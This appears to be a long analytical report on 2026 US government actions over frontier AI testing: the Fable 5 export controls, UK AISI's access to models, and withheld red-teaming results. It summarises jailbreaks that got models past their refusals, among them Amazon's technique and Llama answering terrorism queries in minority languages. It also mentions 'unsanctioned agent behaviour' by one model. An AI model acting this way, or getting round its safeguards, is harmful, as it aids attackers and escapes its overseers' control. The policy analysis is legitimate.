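Moussouris has spent much of her career working on how outsiders should report security flaws. She created the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay people for finding such flaws, and she co-wrote the international standards for disclosing them. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In Luta Security's post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the flaws in Amazon's test were either already public or planted by the researchers. In her view, Fable had done what defenders need a model to do every day, and Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model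 worse at protecting software. She added that export controls don't reach foreign models or models that anyone can download, many of which she expected to match Fable within months.

Moussouris's argument is more convincing about Fable's abilities than about its safeguards. If weaker models can find the same flaws, Amazon's test gave an attacker little that was new. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, also noted that the technique did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which was combining several flaws into a complete attack without human help. But Anthropic had built Fable to refuse much security work, and Amazon's researchers got it to do some anyway. Officials could reasonably wonder whether the same weakness in the safeguards would allow more harmful requests. Moussouris's summary also omits the exploit and mentions only scripts for testing repairs. The exploit and the scripts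 may be the same output, because a script can test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw.

thezvi, who sided with Moussouris, proposed an experiment that could have settled much of this. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw and weaker models had not. People who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software, some using Fable with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did clearly better, that would show the jailbreak was dangerous. Neither side reports such a result in its account of the dispute.

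On 15 June security professionals published an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter. About 100 people, including staff at Nvidia, Google and Adobe, had signed it by the time Kahn wrote about it. They argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI could do the kind of review that Amazon had got from Fable. They also objected that the order took a useful tool away from defenders while Chinese models were improving. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export limits, asked in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* whether security concerns were really behind the decision.

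The letter is good evidence of what working specialists could already do with other models, but it isn't a second review of Amazon's findings. Moussouris wrote that the other signatories hadn't yet read the report. By her account, she was apparently the only outside expert who had, so the public case against the government's technical judgment depended heavily on one person.

### How the models came back

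Talks began with calls on Saturday, the day after the order. Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke for the government, while co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck spoke for Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, Herrera and Nolan reported. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

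The mood improved after Amodei stopped taking part directly. A person familiar with the calls told Wired that Brown "can actually engage" and called Amodei a "weirdo". Thubron repeated the "weirdo" remark in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*. The department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable the next day.

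Anthropic had to make two commitments in return. In a letter of 30 June that Bloomberg saw, Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models". Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither commitment, as Bloomberg described them, concerns who may review a security report.

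Anthropic also trained a new classifier that screens requests and blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the classifier changes which requests reach Fable, not the model's abilities. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

The repair partly contradicts Moussouris, who had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because Anthropic blocked the technique almost completely. But she had also predicted that any repair would hinder defenders, and the company conceded that it was flagging more harmless work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that every American developer was now under pressure to make its models refuse too much, to avoid being the next to receive an export order. That is plausible, though she did not name a developer that had tightened its safeguards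 for this reason.

### The remark about her politics

The phrase "radical Democrat" comes from Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a 15 June article about bad relations between Anthropic and the administration. The article puts the phrase in quotation marks without naming or describing a speaker, and the sentence reads as the reporters' summary of what they had heard. Axios added that Chris Krebs had celebrated the expert, and described Krebs as someone "who Trump just fired", but Trump fired him in 2020, when Krebs ran the federal cybersecurity agency and had contradicted Trump's claims of election fraud.

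Kahn's article in Fortune the same day attributed the phrase to one unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking. He wrote that, by this source's account, hiring Moussouris might have inflamed tensions and "precipitated the export controls". The Axios text doesn't support this. It introduces the complaint with "Following Anthropic's models going dark", and places the reviewer after both the shutdown and Anthropic's blog post about it. The idea that she helped cause the order seems to have originated in Fortune's retelling, unless Kahn was reading an earlier version of the Axios article.

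Moussouris did not mention the remark in either of her posts about Fable. The articles by Axios and Kahn include no response to it from her, Krebs, Anthropic or the White House.

The choice of reviewer could have helped cause the order only if officials regarded Moussouris as a political opponent, knew about her role before Lutnick sent his letter, and let her role influence their decision.

There is some evidence that officials disliked her politics, but not much. Somebody evidently described her that way to a reporter, and the wording suggests that the person knew officials' views, but we can't tell from it whether Lutnick, Bessent or Trump shared them or had heard of her. Her own post after the controls ended still lists her seat on the Commerce Department's committee. A department that considered her an enemy might have removed her, though officials may not have connected her with the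 committee seat. Her earlier place on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, isn't evidence either way. The administration removed the members of every Homeland Security advisory committee in January 2025, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, so a dismissal from that board would not have singled anyone out.

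Timing is the biggest difficulty. Her post begins by recalling that Anthropic had "recently" sent her the report and that nobody had expected an export order. This could mean that she had the report before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, or equally that she received it that night. Even if she had it earlier, officials would have needed to know that, and no account of the calls has Amodei or anyone else mentioning her. Her public comments responded to the order and so came after it, as did Krebs's praise for her analysis.

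Her involvement also does not seem to explain any part of the decision. Axios reported that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier because a foreign company with suspected Chinese ties had received Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that it had cut off that customer without needing a threat. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. Then Amazon and at least five other companies called, and Amodei argued with officials who wanted him to comply.

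Other explanations for the order also don't involve her. Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance* suggests that Anthropic had praised its safeguards so highly that an ordinary jailbreak shocked the government. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, told the story as a parable about a drug company and wondered whether the regulator really wanted a remedy or an apology. Warner's suspicion of hostility towards Anthropic is also reasonable, since the company was suing the Pentagon at the time, but any such hostility would have existed whichever expert Anthropic had chosen.

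The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, after the shutdown, at least one person close to the administration listed the choice of Moussouris among the things that had annoyed officials. Her involvement could have soured the talks a little, but Wired's sources blamed the friction on Amodei, and the government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them. No report describes an official asking Anthropic to drop her, so the case isn't a full example of informal pressure over a reviewer.

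A developer could still conclude from it that it should pick reviewers whom officials like better. One person familiar with the order told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after this. A company that has just lost its best product for 18 days has a strong reason to avoid irritating officials even slightly, and switching reviewers takes little effort. If a company does switch for this reason, outsiders will probably never hear about it.

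### The memorandum against Chris Krebs

On 9 April 2025, years after Krebs's dismissal, Trump signed a presidential memorandum titled *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. It ordered agencies to revoke any security clearance Krebs held and to review his conduct in government. It also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne, while they reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest.

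SentinelOne responded that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. The memorandum still led Krebs, a senior executive, to resign within about a week. He said he wanted to fight the matter without the company.

The action against Krebs was far more formal than anything that happened to Moussouris. A president publicly signed a memorandum, gave reasons and used his clear authority over clearances. The remark about Moussouris came from an unnamed speaker, and there is no sign that the government took any action against her or her company. The memorandum also concerned Krebs's time in office, including his statements about the 2020 election, while Moussouris had given an opinion on a technical report.

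The memorandum gives companies a reason to take such remarks seriously. It applied to SentinelOne's cleared staff because they shared an employer with Krebs, though they had no part in his work as a federal official. A developer that heard officials complain about a reviewer, and about Krebs's support for her, would know that this administration had already penalised a company over its connection to a person. The developer would therefore be more likely to see the complaint as a threat, and American courts consider that perception as one factor. The memorandum doesn't show that the officials meant to make a threat, and it isn't evidence of why Lutnick sent his letter 14 months later.

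### Whether officials should have a say

Officials have a legitimate interest in who reads a report like Amazon's. A document that explains how to get past a safeguard can help an attacker, so a developer shouldn't share it freely. If the government adds classified material, it can require readers to hold a security clearance.

This argument applies only to classified material, and the accounts of Amazon's report do not call it classified. According to most of the coverage, Amazon's researchers wrote it, but The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026), called it the White House's report. If officials did write part of it, they had a stronger claim to decide who saw it. But under a general rule that only people with clearances may review security reports, an administration could exclude a critic without discussing the critic's findings. The Krebs memorandum shows that a president can revoke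 the clearance of someone whose public statements angered him.

Conflicts of interest are a better reason for concern. Anthropic chose Moussouris, and a developer under pressure can look for a reviewer who is likely to agree with it. Her conclusion was fairly predictable because she had served on the American expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The agreement's 2013 rules on intrusion software covered much ordinary defensive work, and the group eventually won exemptions. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, which rules out the most obvious conflict, but Anthropic could still have chosen her because it expected her to agree.

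The government's own experts had conflicts too. If the reports are right, the NSA had been pushing for export controls before it verified Amazon's findings, so it was checking evidence for a policy it wanted. Amazon, as a large investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money if the government acted against the company, which makes its warning more credible. Still, if officials asked Amazon to run the test, it also had a reason to produce a finding. A fair rule about conflicts would require everyone who assesses a flaw, including government agencies, to disclose such interests.

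Partisanship is a much harder objection to defend. To check whether Moussouris was right, someone could have given the same code to other models and compared the answers. thezvi, writing a few days after the order, had not seen anyone claim that she was lying or mistaken. Her politics might give officials a reason to check her work more carefully, but not to conclude that it is wrong.

An official might answer that nobody can repeat a set of tests during an emergency, and that a government has to rely on people it trusts. That is a fair point about the afternoon of 12 June, but less so about the following weeks, when officials had the time and staff to check. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Chris Fall of CAISI was holding technical meetings in Washington while the controls were in place.

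A political veto would also make reviews less useful to the government. Readers already discount a favourable finding from an expert the developer picked, and they would discount an unfavourable one just as heavily if they knew officials had removed everyone they considered a Democrat. The government loses little by letting a developer choose freely, since it can give the same report to its own expert and publish any disagreements. In June 2026 the government said it had run its own tests, and even a short public summary of the results would have let other specialists judge whether Moussouris had missed something.

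## Limits on which testers may see a model

Katie Moussouris could criticise the export order because Anthropic had shown her the report on Fable 5. A government that decides who sees a model, and when, can prevent such criticism without changing anyone's report, since testers can't describe flaws in a model they have never used. In 2026, American officials asked developers to make British testers wait, approved the first users of an OpenAI model one by one, and barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

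### The request to test in America first

In September, ONCD asked that US agencies test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before UK AISI did. A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

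The evidence that officials made the request is fairly good, since an American official defended the request and a British one confirmed it. The terms of the request are much less clear, because the press accounts don't quote it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it set a time limit or mentioned any consequence for refusing.

The time limit matters a great deal to a tester who works before launch. UK AISI loses little by going second if American agencies finish in a week and the launch is a month away. But if the developer launches as soon as the agencies finish, UK AISI has no time to test the model before launch, just as if it had been refused access.

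### Anthropic and Mythos 5.1

Before Politico published its story on 24 September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access for pre-release testing. It released the model only to approved members of Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

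In his letter telling Parliament that only American organisations had the model, Henry de Zoete added that UK AISI was in daily conversation with developers, including Anthropic, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and Mint quotes him as saying that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". His wording is careful, since he does not promise Parliament that the institute will see every important model.

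Anthropic has not explained its decision. It said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". So the government had some say in who would get Mythos 5.1 next, but the announcement does not identify who decided to exclude foreign partners initially. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude UK AISI, but the Financial Times could not confirm this.

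The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but, like UK AISI, did not get access to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic was keeping its newest model inside the United States, not reacting to something UK AISI had done.

### Whether the request came before the launch

None of these accounts gives the date of ONCD's request. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example, which makes sense only if officials had asked by 1 September. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, drawing on the Telegraph in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), dates the White House's decision to late September but also reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 in response. These two claims cannot both be right, and the September date may be that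 of Politico's article.

The official described a policy for "every new frontier model", which supports an earlier date for the policy but fits poorly with events in June. That month, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says the US government also tested Fable before launch, but doesn't say which government tested it first. If the US did, the official's claim could be true of June as well; otherwise, the policy was newer than the official implied.

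GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI released it in the same week as Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI had tested it before release. But OpenAI might have shared the model with UK AISI before ONCD made its request, or after US agencies had finished with it, and neither would have gone against the request.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro interpreted the request as covering these models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld within a month. ITPro may be right, but the other accounts of Politico's story mention only "new" models, and nobody at UK AISI or the companies has confirmed its interpretation in these reports.

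| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes | Westminster Brief |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | Mint |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed, reportedly not | ITPro |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, according to OpenAI | TRT Haber |

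The US government probably influenced who could use Mythos 5.1 at launch, since Anthropic itself described coordinating with it. But nobody has shown that the ONCD request was the reason UK AISI did not get access.

### How Britain got its access back

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across British government departments, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. After Mythos 5.1 launched, a British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared the start of a trend.

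The government publicly played down the effect of the request. When Bloomberg asked about it, the government replied that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with Washington and both companies, according to Business Standard. The timing was awkward because Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". President Trump, whom he met on 22 September, dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

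Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph had reported the day before that Washington had reversed its request. Kommersant's summary attributes the reversal to Narayan's lobbying and adds that UK AISI would get early access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to The Straits Times.

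If both newspapers had their facts right, the request stopped applying within 17 days of becoming public. Narayan's announcement that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon fits the reversal but doesn't prove it, because Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. OpenAI's statement that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release is better evidence.

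The position is less certain for Anthropic. The Next Web suggested in September that the company's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 had been an exception. Neither Narayan's speech, as reported, nor Kommersant's summary mentions an Anthropic model that UK AISI has tested since, and the British government may never say whether there has been one. When an MP asked in January which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That policy probably helps the institute keep developers' trust, but it may also keep the public from finding out when a developer stops sharing models.

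### Approval "customer by customer"

In June 2026 the White House itself approved the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A source familiar with the situation told CNN that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI accepted this limit on access as a step towards a public launch.

Sam Altman objected only mildly to approval "customer by customer". According to Gold, he wrote in his memo that it was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work with officials and the rest of the industry on a more sustainable approach. He doesn't mention outside testing in the quoted parts of the memo.

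The White House made its request after the export order of 12 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so the limits lasted less than four weeks. In that time, academics who test models through ordinary accounts had to wait unless officials approved them as partners. CNN's report doesn't mention testers who had agreements with OpenAI, so it is unclear what happened to them. The report also names no tester that the government turned away.

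A list of approved customers gives officials finer control than a general rule. They can leave out one laboratory without announcing a policy or giving a reason, and the laboratory may not learn whether officials rejected it or OpenAI never proposed it. It would also struggle to find anyone to appeal to. CNN reported that the companies themselves were unsure which agency was in charge, because the White House had approached OpenAI and the Commerce Department had dealt with Anthropic. Brad Carson, who runs a political fundraising group that favours AI safety rules, described the government's approach to Fable as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

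The treatment of another OpenAI model casts doubt on whether officials were following a consistent rule. On 22 June, while Anthropic's foreign users were still locked out, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber and announced wider partnerships with organisations in seven countries and the EU. The model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). One benchmark can't establish that two models are equally dangerous, and officials may have had other information, but the White House did not respond when Axios asked about the difference in treatment.

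### What a nationality rule does to a test team

A bar on foreign nationals can disrupt a testing team that works entirely inside the United States. Suppose an American non-profit has ten testers, four of them foreign citizens on work visas, and a developer gives the group 15 working days with a new model before launch. The full team could do 150 person-days of testing. If the government bars foreign nationals, the six Americans can do only 90 in that time. They would need another two weeks to do the rest, and the developer is unlikely to postpone the launch that long. Permanent residents could normally keep testing, because ordinary export rules generally treat them like citizens.

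Losing particular skills can be worse than losing time. Suppose the group's ten testers cover five subjects, such as biology and network security, with two specialists in each. If the four foreign testers are spread at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one subject loses both its specialists (130 of the 210 ways to pick four people out of ten). The group would then have to skip that subject or give it to people who know less about it. Whichever four testers it lost, the group would also have trouble checking its work. If a second specialist normally has to reproduce each finding, it could do this in at most three of the five subjects, and possibly in only one.

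The six who remain would have to keep controlled material away from their four colleagues, with separate storage and meetings. Because nobody has settled whether a model's answers count as exports, a cautious group would withhold the test transcripts from the four as well. A developer could avoid this by choosing all-American teams, so foreign specialists might lose work even on models that no export rule covers.

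Such a rule excludes nearly everyone at a foreign government's institute. Xander Davies, UK AISI's red-team leader, is American and could still use the model as a private person. But *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, in the newsletter keepingpacenews, reports that the June restrictions also applied to foreign governments and companies. If so, Davies could not have used the models for his job.

### The June letter and UK AISI

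The June letter therefore seems to have barred UK AISI from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though the institute had already tested both. The letter made no exception for allies, as Australian experts complained in their *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026). The European Commission also objected, saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

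It is unclear whether the institute lost access. In the House of Lords on 16 June, the minister said that the models were unavailable worldwide, that the British government was in touch with the US government, and that it wasn't for her to discuss American export control decisions. She did not say whether UK AISI could still use the models. Anthropic had cut off access for every customer, but a government tester may have had a separate connection.

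Any interruption was short, because the controls lasted only 18 days. By early September UK AISI had published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so it had clearly worked with the model, though possibly before the letter. UK AISI had finished its pre-release tests by the time the letter arrived. If Lutnick had sent it a month earlier, UK AISI might have had no results.

### The case for American tests first

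The official's security reason for the September request can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A new model may be able to find and exploit flaws in American systems that nobody has fixed yet.
2. If American agencies get the model first, they can fix many of those flaws.
3. Sharing the model with UK AISI in the meantime would noticeably increase the chance that someone exploits the flaws before then.
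4. The added safety is worth more than the testing that Britain's delay would cost.

If all four hold, British testers should wait. New models can very likely find unfixed flaws, as Mythos did in Firefox.

Defenders can also use a head start. Narayan said that advanced AI had helped two British government pilots find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that a central monitoring service had cut the time the government took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. As a rough guide, an agency that needs 50 days for a repair would not finish within the 30 days of early access that Trump's June order allows, while one that needs eight could finish several rounds. But the agency has to use the model to search its own systems and then repair them, which is different work from measuring how dangerous the model is. The official did not say whether any American agency was doing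 this.

The claim that sharing with UK AISI adds much risk is the weakest part of the argument. Roughly 50 companies and other partners had the original Mythos, and a set of American organisations received Mythos 5.1 before UK AISI could see it. Any of them could leak. Excluding UK AISI, whose staff come partly from British intelligence, makes a difference only if it is less secure than the others or can do more harm.

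Officials could reply that a foreign government tester can do more harm, because government testers often get copies of models without the usual refusals and a foreign state might use what it learns for its own hacking. These concerns are serious, and the White House had reportedly already clashed with Anthropic over a foreign customer with suspected Chinese ties. But none of the officials quoted in these accounts accuses UK AISI of a leak or of misusing a model.

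The exclusions may also have a motive that the security argument leaves out. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models could therefore look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride expected more exclusions and called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Trump's "globalist scheme" remark fits this view, as does the official's point that the companies are American. But the companies' nationality gives Washington a reason to demand its own test without explaining why Britain can't test at the same time.

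### What the delay costs

The harm from a delay depends on how much UK AISI would find that American testers would miss. The US centre has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. UK AISI says it has measured AI's hacking abilities for more than three years, as the Swiss broadcaster RFJ reported in *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that UK AISI had more overall capacity than the US centre, and called UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

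Comparing budgets somewhat overstates the gap, because other American agencies, reportedly including the National Security Agency, also test models. A fair comparison would include all the testers available to the US government, but much of their work is secret.

A second team of testers could be worth having even if the American team were stronger. Suppose American testers catch 60% of a model's serious flaws, British testers catch 70%, and each team's misses are independent of the other's. Together they would miss only 12% (0.4 × 0.3), compared with 40% for the Americans alone. These figures are invented, and the real gain would be smaller because teams tend to find the same obvious flaws. Americans would still benefit, since they use the same models and depend on the same safeguards. Government testers had already led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguards in 2025, and such findings are more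 useful before launch than after.

A short head start for US agencies is easier to justify than an open-ended wait, at least for models with exceptional hacking abilities. The US government could promise that UK AISI would get each model after a fixed number of days and always before launch. It could also let the institute start testing immediately in areas such as biology, where early access does not help anyone fix security flaws in American computers, though this would work only if the developer could limit what the testers did with the model.

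Better evidence could show whether even a short delay is worthwhile. The case for American tests first would be much stronger if US agencies could show that they had repaired serious flaws during a head start, or if someone traced a leak to a foreign tester. It would be weaker if UK AISI regularly found serious problems that the Americans had missed, or if US agencies made no repairs while the British waited. OpenAI could also help by publishing the dates when each government received GPT-6.2 Astra, which would not reveal the model's weaknesses.

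## Safety findings that governments kept back

A public body that tests a company's model can withhold the results, and outsiders may have no other way to get them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has never released a report on an October 2024 red-teaming exercise. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

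### The Arlington exercise

About 40 researchers spent two days in October 2024 attacking AI products at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. Wired reported in August 2025 that the participants' findings had never been published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises that article.

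The researchers attacked four products: Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' paper, reports that the products' owners had applied to take part. The organisers picked the red-teamers from the 30 best performers in an online contest with 457 entrants, so the figure of 40 probably includes other people at the conference. Two teams tried to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for red-teaming.

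The red-teamers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. Some categories in NIST's guide were too vague to use. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many of the 139 were serious, or how many were variations on one trick.

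Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the findings were withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government now cared mainly about weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

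One participant independently confirmed in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group had written a report that was never published, and invited readers to draw conclusions from the date, January 2025. Participants are less reliable sources on why it was withheld, since NIST would have decided that internally. If Wired's sources are right, officials held the report back because they guessed the incoming administration would dislike it, without anyone in that administration having to ask. The Decoder's headline calls this political pressure, but avoiding a conflict with an incoming administration is different from receiving a demand from it.

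The theory about diversity has some circumstantial support. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and the Arlington teams had used a supplement to that framework as their guide. But the plan also called for the kind of red-teaming they had done.

NIST did publish a report on a related exercise, which is easy to mistake for the Arlington one. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers tried to make the applications reveal television spoilers, recommend harmful meals or plan nonsensical trips. So NIST was willing to publish some red-teaming results. The Arlington findings were more sensitive both politically and for security, and comparing the two exercises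 doesn't show which kind of sensitivity mattered.

NIST does not appear to have released the Arlington report since. Kennedy and colleagues describe how the exercise worked but don't list the flaws, and they refer to NIST as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

### What CAISI used to publish

CAISI's public work includes a May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then among the best American models. CAISI ran its own tests in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. It concluded that the model was closer to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model nearly matched the leaders in mathematics, and it cost less to run than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini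 in five of seven tests.

Because CAISI had published those results, companies could use them to choose a model and other analysts could dispute them. CAISI claimed that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening. The Decoder compared this claim with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which showed a fairly steady gap, and suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI may well have been wrong about the trend.

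CAISI also published work on safeguards. In 2025 it reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Its later *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which people attacked AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), which CAISI ran with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and others.

### How the reports stopped

The White House intervened in CAISI's staffing before it intervened in the reports. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days. The Commerce Department had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing his onboarding, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave after White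 House officials realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, which could have been a fair concern. But he had also worked for OpenAI, and nobody is reported to have objected to that. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

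On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would give government scientists new models before release to check for security flaws. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement was gone from the department's website by the afternoon of 11 May. The department gave no reason. The Journal's sources later said that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI security. Neither Reuters nor the Journal reported that the agreements themselves had ended.

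President Trump signed the order on 2 June. About a week later the Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre could continue testing privately. Some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and resented that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

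CAISI nevertheless published at least two more assessments. It finished one of GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. On 23 July CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both institutes measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser:

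| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the Chrome flaws | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

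So the halt was not total, although later press accounts often describe it that way. Both July assessments were of Chinese models. Officials may have made an exception for those, since the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, but no source reports one. The Kimi K3 assessment is also hard to reconcile with a security reason for the halt, because it published hacking scores for American models with their safeguards switched off, which a cautious official might want to hide.

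On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported a bigger role for the National Security Agency but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". On 13 August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify Burns's removal, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports by 1 September.

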